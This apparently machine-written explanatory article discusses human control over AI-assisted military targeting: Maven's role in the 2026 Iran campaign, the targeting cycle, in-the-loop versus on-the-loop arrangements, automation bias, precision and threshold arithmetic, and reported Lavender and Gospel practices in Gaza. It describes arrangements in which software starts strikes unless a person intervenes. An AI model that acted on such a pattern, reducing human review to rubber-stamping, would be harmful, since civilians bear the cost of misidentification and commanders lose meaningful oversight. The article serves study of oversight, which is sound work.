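# Human control and ownership of targeting decisions when military data analysis proposes the target

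## How data analysis produces a proposed target

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against, set priorities among the choices and match a response to each. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only on a computer network. The response can be a missile, a jamming signal or a message meant to change someone's behaviour. Several armed forces now use software to search surveillance and intelligence data for possible targets, and usually have a person approve the result. This software is a type of decision support system, which analyses data and gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations but does not itself use force. One of the best documented examples is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military and which American commanders used in the air campaign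 against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

### More data than analysts can read

*Framing the Big Data Ethics Debate for the Military* (Schneider, Lyle and Murphy, 2015) defines big data as collections so large and complex that ordinary database tools struggle to process them. Some of this data is structured, meaning it sits in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. Photographs and video feeds are unstructured, and a computer cannot simply look up what they contain. Schneider and his co-authors had army personnel records in mind, but targeting depends far more on unstructured material such as drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted communications and documents.

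In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more cameras than people trained to watch them. Some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery. Keeping up would therefore take about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more imagery than Maxar's.

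Analysts spent much of their limited time on clerical work. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the first attempt to automate the task, put the share at 80 percent in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Analysts typically typed what they noticed on screen into a spreadsheet by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project under Shanahan, later recalled spending 97 percent of the time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Both men were arguing for automation and their percentages are impressions, but the Maxar figure alone clearly shows the shortage.

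Schneider and colleagues warn that very large data sets tend to yield many statistically significant but spurious relationships. A pattern in someone's movements or calls can exist in the data without being evidence that the person is a fighter.

### The targeting cycle

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes targeting as a long decision process, though civilians tend to picture it as the moment of attack. Western forces call this process the targeting cycle. The version in *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, has six phases.

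| Phase | What commanders and staff do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | Turn political direction into military objectives and pick from the categories of target that NATO's governing council has approved | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
| 2. Target development | Study the adversary as a system, identify its parts, check that each candidate is valid and lawful | Target lists and a no-strike list |
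| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match weapons or other means to targets, estimate harm to civilians | Draft prioritised list |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Rank the targets; the commander approves or cancels | Approved prioritised list |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Plan the missions, attack, redirect forces if priorities change | Orders to units |
| 6. Assessment | Measure the effects, track civilian casualties | Advice to strike again or to drop the target |

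The phases overlap in practice, and staff move back and forth between them. Most of the checking happens in phase 2. An entity first goes on a candidate list and moves to the joint target list only after validation. During validation, the operations staff confirm that the entity fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources behind it are accurate and credible. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds a step called vetting, in which the national intelligence agencies check the quality of the intelligence. The approved prioritised list at the end of phase 4 is a formal order to engage. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of this work. Software that changes how they work therefore affects most of the decision, long before anyone aims a weapon.

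In NATO usage, calling something a "target" does not give legal permission to attack it. A legal assessment must come before any attack, and it rests largely on three principles. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the strike if the target proves not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive.

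How much time the staff have for these checks depends on whether the target is deliberate or dynamic. Deliberate targeting covers known targets that the staff have developed in advance and either schedule for a set time or hold on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that were unexpected or identified too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a bunker discovered this morning is a dynamic target even though it will never move. The staff still have to develop, validate and rank dynamic targets, but faster. Deliberate targets allow more time for care, but their files can go out of date between the first validation and the attack, so American doctrine treats validation as continuous until the strike.

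### Maven, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it after a modest demonstration. A San Francisco start-up had trained a model on unclassified drone video for $120,000, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, according to Lawfare's review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. The project first aimed to detect 38 classes of object in video from the campaign against Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense.

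Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The work then expanded from spotting objects in video to combining data sources. By 2024 the installation at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In May of that year, a five-year contract extended the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the military's top regional and functional headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see and act on those models' output.

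Large language models, which work with ordinary text and conversation, were added in late 2024, when Palantir connected Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Claude in 2026 after a dispute over permitted uses. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. An anonymous official said they made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but neither figure comes with a published test.

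### One detection, step by step

Suppose that a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher.

People have already shaped what the software will find by deciding where to send the drone, which feeds to connect and how to maintain the databases of enemy forces. The software combines the feeds, radar signals, intercepted communications and stored intelligence on one map, which also shows the positions of friendly units. Aalok Mehta, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, described the system to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay". Before the system was introduced, analysts might carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data.

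A computer-vision model then detects the truck in the video and draws a yellow box around it. Older decision support tools follow fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always gives the same answer. A machine-learning model labels the object a launcher based on how closely it matches the objects labelled "launcher" in its training data. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comments on a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, points out that this makes the output harder to predict and explain. An analyst is supposed to look at the box and confirm or reject the label.

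If the label stands, a user can nominate the truck as a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how in March 2026. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes him describing the steps as "left click, right click, left click". The detection becomes a card on a digital board whose columns represent the stages of targeting, from identification to evaluation after the strike. Palantir restricts these actions to users with the right permissions. So a person decides to nominate the truck, and the software moves its data along with the nomination. After the clicks, the staff must still validate the target as doctrine requires.

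According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and to rank the targets by strategic importance. People choose the ranking criteria, and the commander approves the final order.

To pair the truck with a weapon, the software's recommendation algorithm then ranks the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel. It can also propose a route of attack and a munition. A user compares the options and picks one.

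The last step is approval by a commander with target engagement authority, the delegated power to approve an attack. The order goes out through the same system, and the user watches the result on the sensor feeds. After the strike, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, restarting the cycle. A mistake in the yellow box can persist through every later step, because ranking and pairing both rely on the label.

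### The scale of use against Iran

CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. A Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

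Officials credit Maven with helping to strike the targets, but neither total separates targets that software first detected from those that analysts had on file before the war. Because the campaign was planned, many of the targets struck on its opening day were probably already on file. An earlier comparison isolates the effect on labour somewhat better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. This comparison also measures output and does not show how many targets were correctly identified. The White House maintained that every target in Iran was a legitimate military one, while Klare notes that news organisations documented destroyed civilian facilities.

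### Decision support, autonomous weapons and three kinds of risk

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing such weapons. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that this has drawn attention away from software that is used earlier in the targeting process and may matter more. They also use the word "support" with reservations, because using it assumes that the software strengthens the human role.

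With Maven, a person approves the target, so it counts as decision support, though sometimes only narrowly. Palantir representatives described to Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, an arrangement in which an operator approves a target and the software sends the data straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, so the pilot need only release the missile. The company says that a human stays in the loop and that its military customers decide how much to automate, within the law. The Pentagon says Maven is not a weapon, but Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army general, answered "absolutely" when Manson asked him whether it was a weapons system, according to Hvylya's account of Manson's WIRED article.

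A commander who approves a target that software has proposed runs a legal risk, an ethical risk and a public risk. The legal risk is breaking the law or incurring liability, for instance by approving an attack on a building that the records wrongly list as military. A US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, and outdated intelligence is the leading explanation. The ethical risk is acting wrongly even if lawfully, as when nobody has seriously weighed the deaths that a lawful attack will cause. The public risk is losing public trust and political support, which Project Maven faced within about a year of its founding, when Google's employees protested and the company left the project.

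## Degrees of human involvement, and who judges first

Palantir uses the most common terms for people's roles in an automated system when it says that a human stays in the loop. "The loop" means the algorithmic decision process, a usage that *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action before carrying it out. A person is on the loop if the system acts without waiting for approval while the person watches and can stop it. People are off the loop if nobody can approve or stop the action once it has started.

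People mostly use these terms about autonomous weapons, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests dropping them even there. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on such weapons in 2023. That policy requires human judgement over the use of force and never mentions a human in the loop. He gives the example of a future missile that would search for its own target after launch, with nobody able to overrule it. Everyone would then be off the loop, but a commander would still have authorised the attack and an operator would have fired the missile, much as they do with today's radar-guided missiles.

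Decision support has a similar problem, because human involvement can vary between stages of a single system. With Maven, an analyst is supposed to confirm or reject each detection, and a commander approves the strike. Nobody routinely reviews the trucks and buildings that the software did not flag, so people can be in the loop for the attack but off the loop for much of the search.

### What the labels leave out

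Being in the loop can involve very different work, depending first of all on whether the person or the machine makes the initial judgement. In a machine-first decision, the person sees the machine's proposal before forming their own judgement. In a human-first decision, the person commits to a judgement before seeing the machine's proposal.

The person also needs evidence and time. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that an operator who cannot explain the reason for a recommendation cannot validate the target, legally or operationally. It adds that someone with only seconds to veto a machine's decision becomes a "procedural cog". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 shared this concern about speed.

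Finally, refusal has to be a real option. A formal power to refuse is worth little if hesitating damages an officer's career. Screen design can also discourage refusal. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, writes in *The Triage Trap* that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

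### One building, five arrangements

Suppose a military database lists a building on the edge of a town as a militia depot. The entry was correct when an intelligence officer made it four years ago. The files also record what has happened since. The militia has left, and a carpenter now rents the building. Last month's satellite images show timber stacked in the yard. Trucks still come and go, and a known militia member's phone has twice connected to a nearby mast.

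In the simplest arrangement, a person judges from raw data. An analyst spends an afternoon on the images, the phone records and the database entry, then writes down what she thinks the building is. She may recognise the timber, or she may be tired and miss it. If she does nothing, nobody attacks. Her data is never completely raw, because the database entry is another officer's judgement and somebody chose what the satellites would photograph. The larger weakness is that there are too few analysts to spend an afternoon on most buildings. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it processes large amounts of data much faster than people can.

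The person can also judge first and have the software check. The analyst writes "depot", and the software then searches the files for signs that she is wrong. Palantir's Target Workbench has an optional function that could work this way. According to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, it scans data sources for civilians near a target, and the user confirms or rejects each finding. The software might flag the carpenter's customers, prompting the analyst to recheck the images. Suppose she wrongly labels 10 of every 100 harmless buildings as depots and the check catches eight of those errors, leaving two. But if she and the software both rely on the four-year-old entry, the check may catch none.

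If the order is reversed, so that the machine proposes and a person investigates, the analyst opens her screen to find a box around the building labelled "militia depot, 91 percent". She still has the afternoon, the files and the power to refuse. But she now asks whether anything is wrong with calling the building a depot, rather than what it is, and stacked timber can look like crates to someone who expects crates. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Her agreement is also weaker evidence than if she had judged first, because it partly follows from the proposal. However, the software may find real depots that no analyst would have had time to look for.

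In the next arrangement, the machine proposes targets and a person approves or rejects each one. The analyst now has 40 proposals an hour, or 90 seconds for each. She sees a picture, the label and the score, but has to go through several menus to find last month's images. Her formal role is the same as when she had the afternoon, since she is still in the loop and may refuse. In practice, she can catch an obvious mistake, such as a mosque marked as a target, but she probably won't notice that a depot has become a workshop.

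The pressure to work like this depends on the number of targets. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take 2,500 analysts on eight-hour shifts if each target got four hours, but only 16 if each got 90 seconds. However, the United States struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, and spending four hours on each of those would take only 170 analysts. The real need would be higher because staff reject many candidates before a strike, and trained analysts are scarce. Still, the number of strikes alone did not rule out a proper investigation of each target.

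In the last arrangement, the machine starts the action and a person may stop it. The software puts the building on the strike plan, assigns an aircraft and sends the order unless an officer cancels within two minutes. If the officer does nothing, whether because of doubt, absence or a lost connection, the attack goes ahead, whereas in the other arrangements doing nothing would leave the carpenter alive. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that under realistic conditions, automation bias, short decision windows and the speed of the machine reduce this kind of supervision to rubber-stamping.

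| Arrangement | First judgement | What the person has to work with | If the person does nothing | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person judges from raw data | Person | Full files, an afternoon | No attack | None, since no machine decides anything |
| Person judges, machine checks | Person | Full files, an afternoon, then the machine's warnings | No attack | In the loop |
| Machine proposes, person investigates | Machine | The proposal, full files, an afternoon | No attack | In the loop |
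| Machine proposes, person clicks | Machine | The proposal, a picture, 90 seconds | No attack | In the loop |
| Machine starts, person may stop it | Machine | An alert, two minutes | Attack | On the loop |

For the carpenter, the change from investigating to clicking probably matters most, though the same label covers both. An officer on the loop who had a day and the full files could protect him better than the analyst with 90 seconds. Talbert calls someone who merely confirms a model's output "structurally present but functionally absent".

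### A dashboard for suicide risk

The same arrangements apply outside targeting. In January 2014 the US Army launched the Commander's Risk Reduction Dashboard, which combined medical records, deployment data and records of corrective action to show unit commanders which of their soldiers might be at high risk of suicide. Schneider and colleagues asked in 2015 whether the program should apply algorithms and make predictions, or let commanders draw their own conclusions from the raw data.

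If the dashboard showed only the data, the commander would be in the same position as the analyst who spends an afternoon with the files. If it showed a prediction, the decision would be machine-first, and the effect would depend on whether the commander then talked to the soldier or simply accepted the score. The 2015 discussion did not consider having the commander name the soldiers he was worried about before the software showed him any he might have missed. That order would suit the dashboard well because a commander may know things no database records, such as that a soldier's marriage has just ended, while a targeting analyst usually knows a building only through the data.

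The example also shows that a rule to "only show the data" leaves much undecided. The Army's personnel database has more than 2,000 variables for each person, and Schneider and colleagues note that an analyst might routinely use 200 or fewer. Somebody has to choose which records a commander sees, and putting a soldier's medical history beside his disciplinary record already suggests a conclusion. The human-first version does not prevent every harm either. Schneider and colleagues worry that a soldier could lose a promotion because of a risk assessment, and that the prejudgement could come from the algorithm or from the commander.

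Letting software act unless a person stops it is more dangerous in the depot example than in the dashboard example. At the depot, an inattentive officer could let the software kill a carpenter. If the dashboard automatically booked a conversation with a counsellor unless a commander cancelled it, inattention would lead only to an unnecessary appointment. Doing nothing is the more dangerous mistake when a soldier really is suicidal. The five arrangements therefore do not form a ranking from safe to dangerous. The best choice depends on whether the person or the software has evidence the other lacks, and on which error does more harm.

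### Dividing a choice into steps

Asking whether a person or a machine decides assumes that a decision is a single thing. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, reject this assumption. The three US Air Force officers divide every choice into four steps:

1. List the alternatives.
2. Define the possible results of each alternative.
3. Estimate how likely each result is.
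4. Decide how much each result is worth compared with the others.

The officers would give the first three steps to machines, with occasional human input, and keep the fourth for people. Machines can explore more options than a staff can, and people are bad at probabilities, especially when one event depends on another. Weighing a military gain against lives is an ethical judgement, and the officers believe that a commander who makes it remains responsible for the ethics of the decision. The commander can make this judgement in advance by scoring possible outcomes. In their example, destroying an enemy aircraft carrier scores 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet scores −500, so sinking one carrier without loss scores the same as sinking two and losing two fighters. A commander who strongly prefers one of these results has to change the numbers before letting software apply them at machine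 speed.

Suppose the commander responsible for the depot gives 100 points to destroying a real depot, −400 to killing the people in a workshop, and 0 to leaving the building alone. The software estimates a 91 percent chance that the building is a depot, so the expected value of striking now is 0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 400 = 55 points. A third option is to watch the building for two days to learn what it is, and strike only if it is a depot. If the delay subtracts 10 points, the expected value of this option is 0.91 × 100 − 10 = 81 points. An analyst who noticed the age of the database entry might put the chance that the building is a depot at 60 percent.

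| Option | If the chance of a depot is 91 percent | If the chance is 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 55 | −100 |
| Watch for two days, then decide | 81 | 50 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

The commander's values are the same in both columns. If the software lists only "strike" and "leave it alone" and gives a probability of 91 percent, a strike is the best option under those values. If the software also lists watching, waiting is best. If it lists only the original two options but the probability is corrected, leaving the building alone is best. A strike is better than inaction only above 80 percent with these values, so whoever supplies the probability can determine the choice without changing the commander's values.

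Talbert makes a general version of this objection, though he does not discuss the three officers. In what he calls the triage trap, software determines which options reach the commander, who cannot later choose an option it has filtered out. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a person sees the alternatives but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In a training exercise he took part in, an AI system was monitoring a hotel's surveillance cameras for a role-player. The man left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera below others with more confident matches. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage by hand after another sensor suggested that he had left, and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert offers the episode as an illustration of the trap, but it also shows that a person can recover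 a discarded option if something prompts them to look.

DeWees and his co-authors partly allow for this. They write that people may correct an estimate biased by unrepresentative training data, but that the corrections should be marginal. A change from 91 to 60 percent is larger than that. Their division of labour therefore depends on how good the machine's estimates are and whether anyone can tell when they are bad. They concede that the technology still needed much improvement in 2021. Their proposal has the merit of making a commander write down what a life is worth in a given operation, which staffs otherwise leave vague.

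Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty. He also proposes showing the recommendation first and hiding the confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement. The analyst would then see "militia depot" without "91 percent", which removes one influence on her judgement but leaves the decision machine-first. A human-first version would have to hide the label as well. Even then, the analyst could guess why the building was on her screen, unless the software mixed in buildings it had not flagged.

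*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, would give machines more latitude to combine intelligence and classify sensor data but require human approval to designate and engage targets. But calling the building a depot is a classification, made before anyone designates a target. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes how such an error can grow when a system treats its own earlier outputs as confirmed data. After a strike on the workshop, a report of "depot destroyed" could enter the database and make the system more likely to classify the next workshop as a depot.

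Dividing a choice in this way leads to what scholars call distributed agency, in which several people and machines each contribute part of an action and none of them makes the whole decision. For the depot, these include the officer who made the entry, the engineers who trained the model, the analyst and the commander. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that earlier weapons mostly carried out a decision a human had already made, while AI "reaches the verdict itself". That is too strong for decision support, where the software classifies the building and a commander still decides whether to attack it. Large staffs also divided these decisions long before they had such software, as Ekelhof's estimate of the intelligence staff's share of the work suggests. The difference is that a commander who doubts an assessment can ask a colleague how they reached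 it, but may not be able to get a reliable explanation from a model.

### The April 2026 doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of *Joint Targeting*, the doctrine that guides how all the US armed services select and attack targets. It has not published the text. Bloomberg revealed the revision in June after seeing internal documents, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action. Under the revision, AI in future systems could start certain steps while a person supervises.

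Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine's English wording as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words do not establish this, because they do not specify which actions the AI would initiate. The Pentagon denies the stronger reading, and a defence official told Bloomberg that its AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously and that military leaders still control every engagement. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision took several years of work and drew on lessons from past operations.

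Both accounts can be true, since software can start many things before a weapon is involved. If it notices activity at the supposed depot and sends a drone for another look, failing to intervene wastes some flying time, and the new video may save the carpenter. If it adds the building to a candidate list, the staff still have to validate the entry. If it sends the attack order and gives an officer two minutes to cancel, the officer's silence counts as approval. All three cases fit the phrase "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

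The monitor's job would also need defining. In a War on the Rocks commentary that Wondrasek summarises, Craig Douglas Albert describes it as supervising the AI's recommendations and watching for changes around the target, such as the arrival of civilians. Someone monitoring one building could notice customers entering the workshop. The reported doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but the published accounts don't give a limit on how many targets one person may monitor or a minimum time for stopping an action.

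## How reliable a machine-generated target list is

How much a reviewer has to catch depends on the target list's precision, which is the share of its entries that really are what the machine says they are. Accuracy is the share of all the people or objects the system examined that it classified correctly, including the many it rightly ignored. So a system can be almost 99 percent accurate and still produce a list on which a third of the names belong to civilians.

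### From accuracy to precision

Suppose an armed force runs software over records of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. The software flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians. Its list of 27,800 names therefore includes 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. The list's precision, meaning the share of its names that are fighters, is about 65 percent.

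The software has nevertheless classified 988,200 of the million adults correctly, an accuracy of 98.8 percent. That is only slightly higher than the 98 percent it would achieve by flagging nobody, because 98 percent of the adults are civilians.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula. It uses π for the share of the population who are real targets (the base rate), s for the share of real targets that the system flags, and q for the share of innocent people that it flags:

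precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

In the example this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), again about 65 percent. The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software. If only 2,000 of the million adults were fighters, the same software would list 1,800 fighters and 9,980 civilians, and its precision would fall to 15 percent. A good test result in one district is therefore weak evidence of how precise the software will be in a district where fighters are rarer.

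### The threshold

Software of this kind usually gives each person a score, and someone sets the threshold score for putting a person on the list. Suppose the force in the example chooses a stricter threshold, at which the software finds only 60 percent of the fighters but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the civilians.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold | Names added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
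| Fighters listed | 18,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Civilians listed | 9,800 | 980 | 8,820 |
| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 8,000 | |
| Precision | 65% | 92% | 40% |

The last column shows the effect of relaxing the threshold. Most of the added names belong to civilians, although the full list still contains more fighters than civilians.

Choosing between the two thresholds is a targeting decision with no technically correct answer, and people make it before any strike. Choosing the looser one means accepting almost three more wrongly listed civilians for every two more fighters. DeWees and his co-authors wanted to reserve this kind of weighing for commanders, but in practice it may look like a software setting. An officer who later approves a single name cannot see this trade-off in that person's file.

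### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of officers moving such a threshold concerns Israel's war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

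According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the armed wings have no women. He also said they "attacked at a lower threshold" on days when they ran out of targets. At times the definition of a Hamas operative was so broad that the machine marked police officers and civil defence workers. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, later called the threshold arbitrary in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*.

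The 90 percent is a precision, the share of listed people who were correctly identified, because the staff drew their sample from the list. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and the Lieber Institute writes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. The staff checked the list only at the threshold in use at the time. Lowering the threshold later would add names whose accuracy was unknown and probably worse, as in the last column of the table. The staff counted a name as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so some of the people counted as correct may not have been fighters.

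The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the tools autonomously select targets or that the army uses them to strike unlawfully. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under its procedures, a trained analyst must identify every target, an intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error, but it gives no error rate.

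The two accounts differ most on how much checking took place. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say they did, and a written rule does not prove that people under pressure followed it. But the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish how the whole army worked, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their claims. The officers also disagree with one another. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, about when others say the army began to rely on Lavender's list.

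There is better evidence that a scoring tool with an adjustable threshold exists. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes he was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, but it could not document when and where the army used such tools.

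A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other structures. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in about two months, and that the military said it used AI to select many of them. The Conversation cites a former intelligence officer who called the system "a mass assassination factory". The IDF says the system only suggests objects for an analyst to research, and that the analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion.

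Precision is a limited safeguard when the target is a building. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, lists the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's categories of target. An entry can be precise, in that a militant does live at the address, even though the militant's family also lives there.

### Where wrong entries come from

In the worked example, the software's error rates were known and stable. In real systems they are neither, partly because of how those systems learn what a fighter is.

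Human Rights Watch explains that the tool in the 2023 lecture used positive unlabelled learning. The software identifies characteristics shared by people the army already suspects, then searches for those characteristics in everyone else. A high score therefore means that a person resembles previous suspects. If some of those suspects were not fighters, the software learns the wrong pattern and applies it consistently. One of +972's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Including their data would make the software more likely to flag other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

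A list can also become less reliable if conditions change after the system is trained. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, suggests treating frequent changes of phone or address as signs of militancy. In a war, civilians flee their homes, and lose their phones or lend them to relatives. If this raised the share of civilians wrongly flagged in the worked example from 1 to 3 percent, the list would contain 29,400 civilians and its precision would fall from 65 to 38 percent, even though the software had not changed.

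Image recognition has the same weakness. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape. That figure does not separate missed objects from false alarms, so it cannot be used to work out what share of a target list is correct.

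Old records can also cause errors, even when the software processes them correctly. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by accident in the source code of its evacuation website. The population figures for Gaza's 620 blocks were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Someone who used them to estimate how many civilians an attack would endanger could badly underestimate the number in a block that had since filled with displaced families. An old record may also have led to the strike on the school in Minab.

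Errors accumulate across the steps of selecting a target. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such software into legal qualification (which kinds of people are lawful targets), classification (whether this person is one of them), and identification or location (whether he is the person at the place about to be bombed). If each answer were right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. The target may have been a real militant, so checking whether the people on the list were affiliated with Hamas would not have caught this kind of mistake.

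### What a strike leaves to check against

A strike often destroys the evidence that would show whether the target was genuine, and the people killed cannot report a mistake. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment, by contrast, usually hears from the customer and can correct its software. After a strike, the attacker's own assessment may decide what counts as an error. The Intercept (2019) described US findings on Somalia in which the military classed one of the dead as a terrorist, although the person was apparently not even "associated with al Shabaab", the armed group it was fighting. If an armed force presumes that the people it kills are fighters, almost every strike will seem to confirm its list.

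The United States now makes less of this information public. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon has also cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

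Even when a force admits killing a civilian, it may be unable to say whether software contributed. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of a wave of attacks on more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later admitted that it had killed a civilian. When The Independent and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian deaths and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

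### Maven in Somalia

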